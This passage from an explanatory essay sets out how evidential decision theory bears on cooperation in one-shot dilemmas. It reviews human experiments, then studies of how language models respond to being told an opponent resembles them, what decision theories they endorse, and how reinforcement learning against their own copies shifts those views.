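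Shafir and Tversky concluded instead that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. A student who knows that the opponent defected has a good reason to defect, to avoid being the sucker, and one who knows that the opponent cooperated has a different reason to defect, to gain an extra 10 points. A student who doesn't know the opponent's choice has no single reason in view, and may just notice that mutual cooperation gives each player 75 points while mutual defection gives each 30. They also suggested "quasi-magical thinking" as an explanation, meaning that people act as if their choice could influence the opponent's.

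The experiment is evidence against some simpler explanations. Someone who cooperates with a known cooperator gives up 10 points and gives the other player 50, so people who cooperate out of kindness alone should do it in that case too, and people who want to return a favour should do it most of all then. Either motive could explain the 16%, but neither explains why the rate more than doubles when the move is hidden. Habit is harder to rule out, because telling people the opponent's move may prompt them to stop and calculate.

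### A Newcomb problem with points

At the end of the session, Shafir and Tversky gave students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. A computer program had supposedly analyzed the student's earlier choices and filled the second box only if it predicted that the student would take that box alone. The students read that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

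Those two figures give a gap of 75 points, and EDT requires only 20/250, or 8. About 65% of the students took one box.

This design has two advantages over the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody else gains when a student leaves the 20 points, so kindness and fairness can't be the motive. The program has already made its prediction, so a student needn't worry that it will detect a change of mind. The remaining explanations for taking one box are evidential reasoning, failure to think through both possibilities, and doubt about what the students were told. A student who suspects that the computer fills the box after the choice has an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

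Changing the program's two success rates would help to distinguish evidential reasoning from a failure to think through the possibilities. If the rates were 55% and 50%, taking one box would gain 0.05 × 250 = 12.5 points on average but mean giving up 20. An evidential reasoner should then take both boxes, while someone who had failed to think through the possibilities would have little reason to switch.

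### Expecting others to do the same

Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to act as oneself *social projection*. Joachim Krueger and colleagues have argued that it can lead people to cooperate, because a player who projects thinks the other player will probably make the same choice they do, and so prefers to cooperate. This is evidential reasoning in which the player expects the choices to match because of a habit of mind.

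The gap condition is difficult to test by asking people what they expect. Suppose cooperators in the running game think that 70% of others will cooperate, while defectors think that 35% will. The 35-point difference looks large enough, but it is between two groups of people, and the gap condition concerns one person's two estimates, one for each choice she might make. Conditional cooperators would produce the same difference, because they start with an expectation and choose to match it. So would people who adjust their predictions to excuse their choices. Manson and colleagues note, for example, that a defector may predict defection to avoid feeling like a cheat.

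Krueger and colleagues also asked people to predict whether a player would agree to switch strategies, either alone or together with the other player. With the running game's payoffs, a player who starts from mutual cooperation should refuse a joint switch, which lowers her payoff from 2 to 0, and accept a lone switch, which raises it to 3. From mutual defection, she should accept the joint switch and refuse the lone one. Most participants gave these answers. But the questions already state what the other player will do, so ordinary game theory gives the same answers and the result doesn't favour projection over it.

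A more direct approach is to vary how similar the players seem. Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that people cooperate when they think the chance that the other player will make the same choice, which is their perceived similarity, exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. In the running game this threshold is 2/3, the same reliability that EDT requires for cooperation, but Fischer uses it to predict what people will do.

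Similarity changes more than the gap. People may like those who resemble them and be kinder to them, or may expect better treatment from them. Either would increase cooperation even if nobody treated their own choice as evidence. The threshold is a better test than the general trend because it moves with the payoffs. With b = 2, it rises to 3/4, so someone who treats their choice as evidence and puts the similarity at 70% should cooperate in the running game but defect in this one. Kindness could still produce some of that change, since cooperating also does less good when b is smaller.

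### Kindness, confusion and habit

Many people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas without having met the other player or been told how similar the two of them are, so any account of evidential reasoning has to allow for other motives. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared one-shot with repeated games to see how much altruism and reputation could explain. It estimated that about one in eight players were altruists, and found that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain the data.

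Concern for others also comes in several forms, and most experiments can't separate them. When Charness and colleagues raised the payoff from mutual cooperation, more people cooperated. Shields (2022) points out that three motives predict this: wanting a larger total, wanting the worse-off player to do better, and disliking inequality. All three favour the same act when two cooperators get equal payoffs, so Shields used unequal ones.

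Confusion about the rules seems to play a smaller part, at least where experimenters check for it. In the companion experiment, Frank and colleagues briefed participants thoroughly and used a questionnaire to check that they understood the payoffs. Students who weren't majoring in economics still cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 40% for economics majors. Being taught the dominance argument might explain the difference, but so might differences in who chooses to study economics. Participants may also have understood the payoffs without thinking through the dominance argument.

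Habit is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. The review *Human cooperation* argues that people carry over strategies that work in everyday life to anonymous games where those strategies no longer benefit them. Capraro and Halpern think people also carry over the belief that others can see through them. They cite experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which people cooperated more under time pressure, as one would expect if cooperating were the default. A 2017 replication in 21 laboratories found no such effect when it counted all participants, including those who answered too slowly. Anonymity doesn't remove a habit, and face-to-face experiments are even more likely to trigger one, since students who have just talked for half an hour may well feel that they will meet again.

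A cleaner test would keep opponents' average rate of cooperation fixed and vary only the gap. One group would learn that their opponent had already chosen, and that opponents' choices had matched those of earlier players 80% of the time, whether those players cooperated or defected. The other group would learn that opponents had cooperated half the time with both cooperators and defectors. If half of the earlier players cooperated, opponents' overall rate of cooperation is 50% in both groups, so people who are kind, confused or following a habit have little reason to cooperate more in one group than in the other. In the running game, evidential reasoners should cooperate in the first group, where the gap is 60 points, and defect in the second, where it is zero.

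## Do language models cooperate with players they are told resemble them?

Companies are starting to use language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, as agents that buy goods, bid for advertising and trade on people's behalf. Kundu and colleagues point out that users tend to pick one of the few most capable models, so two agents that meet may well run the same one. Even different models may behave alike, because their makers trained them on overlapping data. There is therefore much more reason to expect matching choices from two copies of a model than from two strangers in a laboratory.

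Experimenters can tell a model how similar its opponent is, repeat the question many times and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can study the view a model states about decision theory, the choice it makes in a game the prompt describes, or the real correlation between its choices and another player's. None of these guarantees the others. A model may say that copies should cooperate and then defect against one, or cooperate with an opponent whose choices are uncorrelated with its own.

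When a prompt doesn't mention similarity, recent models play as textbook game theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. In single plays the models defected throughout, whether large or small and whether or not they reasoned at length first. They cooperated more when the rules changed, most of all when players could sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator. This baseline makes models easier to interpret than people, many of whom cooperate out of kindness or habit. If a model that otherwise always defects cooperates when the prompt mentions similarity, general kindness is unlikely to be the reason.

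### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma but added a similarity score. They told the model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent saw the same information. An earlier version of the prompt included only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which some models took to mean similar values or style.

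Nine models each answered ten times at every score from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. Each answer gave a probability of cooperating, and the cooperation rate is the average of those ten probabilities.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps from none to full |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs from none to full over several scores |
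| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Randomises at every score, with a slow rise |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. In a similarity equilibrium of this game, players cooperate if the score is above 50% and defect if it is below. With only ten answers, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the exact height of Claude's peak is uncertain, but a change from none to full cooperation is far too large to be noise.

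Kundu and colleagues ran a stronger test on five of the models by changing the payoffs. If a model weighs similarity against the cost of cooperating, the score at which it starts to cooperate should change with c/b. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves c/b unchanged, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Raising b to 5 or 10 lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%. GPT still always defected. Claude cooperated more at low scores but still stopped at very high ones. When Gemini reasoned at greater length about the original game, it defected below 50% and cooperated above it, which is exactly the equilibrium behaviour.

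The prediction fails with more players. In a three-player public goods game, each dollar that someone contributes returns 50 cents to every player, so contributing a dollar costs 50 cents on balance. The contributor gets 50 cents back for each of the other two players who also contributes. At a score of 50%, a contributor can expect one other player to contribute and so breaks even, which makes the threshold 50% again. Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models may focus on the chance that both other players contribute, which is only 25% at a score of 50%. That would be a mistake here, since only the expected number of other contributors matters.

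Wording also affects the models' choices, although it shouldn't. "20% different" means the same as "80% similar", but when given a difference score, Claude always defected, and Gemma defected unless the score was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that someone had computed a similarity score and that it was unavailable.

### The reasons they write down

Kundu and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the texts. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, but here it is consistent with how the choices changed with the payoffs.

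At a score of 100%, GPT and Claude both used the dominance argument to conclude that the two players, since they reason alike, will both defect. Binmore, who rejected the symmetry argument, would agree. At 80%, Claude sometimes gave the same argument and defected. Other times it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated.

The prompt doesn't specify what an opponent who is 80% similar does the other 20% of the time. Claude's two figures assume that it does the opposite, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. On this reading the score is a reliability, and cooperating is better only above 75%. More often, the models assumed that an opponent who didn't copy them would defect. The score then equals the gap, and the threshold is 50%. A mixture of the two readings could be one reason why the models switched between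 60% and 80% rather than at 50%.

At a score of exactly 50%, Kimi calculated that cooperating and defecting were equally good. It cooperated in one answer and defected in another, on the grounds that defecting has the better worst case and doesn't depend on the score being precise.

### What is the score evidence of?

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it reflects how likely the opponent is to make the same move. To see whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from one of ten tests that both agents had completed. In two of these tests, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, regardless of what the agent wrote, and the score was the share of results that matched.

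Only DeepSeek and Gemma discounted the scores based on coin tosses, and they did so only partly. When the score was 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. Gemini and Claude responded to matching coin tosses much as they responded to matching moral judgements, and GPT defected as always. So half of the models that respond to similarity at all were responding to the word rather than to what had matched. The other tests made little difference either, although the prompt asked the models to think hard about how relevant each test was.

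Even copies can do badly if they take a similarity score at face value. In Chicken, Gemma always went straight when shown a score of 0%. One argument for this is that a completely different driver will do something else. But if two copies of Gemma were shown a score of 0%, they would both go straight and crash.

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with measured ones. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests. The researchers scored similarity in two ways. They counted how often two models gave the same answer, or they showed one model the other's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked how similar the two were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and saw only the similarity score.

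In this game each act of cooperation takes 1 from one player and gives 2 to the other, so the players' average payoff is 1 plus their average rate of cooperation. The payoffs that Kundu and colleagues report therefore imply these rates:

| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 2% | 62% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
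| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |

The models' answers to the exam questions seldom matched, and the models almost always defected when their similarity was scored from those answers. But when they read each other's work on the same questions, they rated themselves as very similar and mostly cooperated.

The highest cooperation rate, 80%, came from a version in which the models rated only each other's explanations on the personality test. GPT had defected at every score in the earlier experiments. If it did so again, 80% was the highest rate the five models could reach, and the other four must have cooperated in every game, including those against GPT, from which they would have earned nothing. A model can explain its answers to a personality test much as GPT does and still make the opposite choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

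### Likeness that models work out for themselves

A model might also cooperate with its copies because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the two explanations in more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Cooperation depended on how much a model expected the other player's choices to match its own, and being the same model mattered only as a sign of that match.

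Models that really are similar can also cooperate more without being told about the similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared how 276 pairs of models represent information internally and had each pair interact in eight games. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated significantly more. This doesn't show that any model treated its own choice as evidence of what the other would choose, since two similar models may simply both be inclined to cooperate.

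In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) let agents infer from behaviour how similar they were. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either the full history of their games together or a record of how both had played against the same other characters. In simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection, agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents, in which an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

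Cooperation is better evidence for the theory when the agents have only played against the same third parties, because agents with a shared history might cooperate for a more ordinary reason, such as returning a favour. But a detailed record can also help an agent predict its partner without comparing the partner to itself, so Kundu and colleagues showed their models only a score.

### How strongly are two copies correlated?

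Two copies of a model are less alike than two runs of a deterministic program, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a model cooperates 70% of the time on a certain prompt, and two copies draw their answers independently. They choose differently 42% of the time. For anyone who knows the model's rate, the chance that one copy cooperates is 70% whether the other cooperates or defects, so the gap between the two cases is zero. This is the same argument as the "tickle" defence, with the rate of cooperation in place of a warm or cold temperament.

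If a model doesn't know its own cooperation rate, its decision is evidence about that rate. Suppose it thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Then the probability that its copy cooperates is 2/3 given that the model cooperates, and 1/3 given that it defects. This gap of 1/3 is just enough for evidential decision theory (EDT) to permit cooperation in the running game, but too small in Kundu and colleagues' standard game, where the threshold is 50%. The gap is larger if the model thinks its rate is probably close to either 0 or 100%.

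Resembling each other doesn't help players when they need to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. The models played once, without communicating. A score of 0 is the payoff of a Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they captured some of the gain from cooperating. In games where both players gain by choosing differently, several of them scored below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice.

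Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can exploit a shared identity only when the copies need to make the same choice, but the two large commercial models they tested were exceptions. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 or more when the copies had to choose differently, higher than its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

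Similarity alone can't produce that result. If two copies receive exactly the same prompt and randomise independently between two options, they choose differently at most half the time, which is the rate the Nash equilibrium already gives them. Something must have distinguished the copies. The experimenters queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, so a convention such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have been enough if both copies adopted it.

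The models did worse in team games. With two teams of two or three agents and three options each, almost every model tested scored below the Nash equilibrium in almost every kind of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of these games because of the cost.

### What models say about decision theory

A model's stated views are easier to collect than its choices. DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40% on these. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect model should score close to 100%. Anthropic combines the capability questions with two other benchmarks in an index of conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about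 questions whose answers nobody can practically verify.

In one capability question, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and she can buy a sleep mask to avoid seeing what is inside. Whether she should buy it depends on her decision theory. If she follows evidential decision theory and sees the million, she will take both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the million out. With the mask on, she would take one box and find the million, so the mask is worth buying. If she follows causal decision theory, she takes both boxes with or without the mask.

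The other 130 questions ask for attitudes, such as whether to take one box or whether to cooperate with an exact copy. More capable models tend to favour EDT on these questions. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported the trend, and Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Better reasoning might lead models to EDT, but they may also have absorbed the opinions of people who discuss these puzzles online. Most of the questions can't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), which also recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy.

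Language models agree about Newcomb's problem much more than philosophers do. An informal survey in early 2026 put the problem to seven leading models, and all of them said they would take one box. A follow-up question replaced the $1 million with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010, so an evidential reasoner should switch to both. Only DeepSeek and Kimi did. Grok calculated both figures and still chose one box, so its answer didn't follow from its calculation.

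Six of the models also answered a counterpart of Nozick's scholar case, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. All six said they would smoke, which fits FDT better than a simple form of EDT. More recently, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 of their answers, but a model that endorses FDT may not act on it. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, scored only about 0.5 in Prisoner's Dilemmas against its own copy, whereas FDT would have it cooperate with an exact twin every time.

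### Training a model against its own copies

In August 2026, researchers tested whether training can change these views. They trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly graded answers more likely and its poorly graded ones less likely. The task was a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model, described in 32 different ways. In one version, two vendors each decide whether to hold or cut their prices.

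For each description, Kimi wrote 16 answers at a time. An answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15, and training then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. With the running game's payoffs (the experiment used b = 2), the grades are:

| Answer | Grade | Difference from the average of 1.5 |
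|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 × 11/15 − 1 = 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Defect | 3 × 12/15 = 2.4 | +0.9 |

Training therefore makes cooperation rarer. This happens with any mix of cooperators and defectors, because a defector's grade is always 1.2 higher than a cooperator's. If all 16 answers cooperate, each earns 2 and training changes nothing, but a single defector would earn 3 and training would start to make defection more common. The process ends when every answer defects and earns 0.

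This grading method uses the same comparison as CDT. It measures how well one answer does while the other 15 stay fixed, although all 16 come from the same model and training changes them together. A grade that also counted what each answer gave its opponents would have favoured cooperation.

The training rewarded only choices, but Kimi's stated views changed too. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times out of 20 afterwards. The twin was still a copy of Kimi, so there was as much reason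 as before to expect their choices to match.

The researchers claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They used a simplified environment designed to make the effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that any company trains its models on games like this one. Ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT much more weakly and less consistently, though there could be far more of that training. Developers might also be able to reverse the change easily by training for the views they want. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large the effect is in the models people use.
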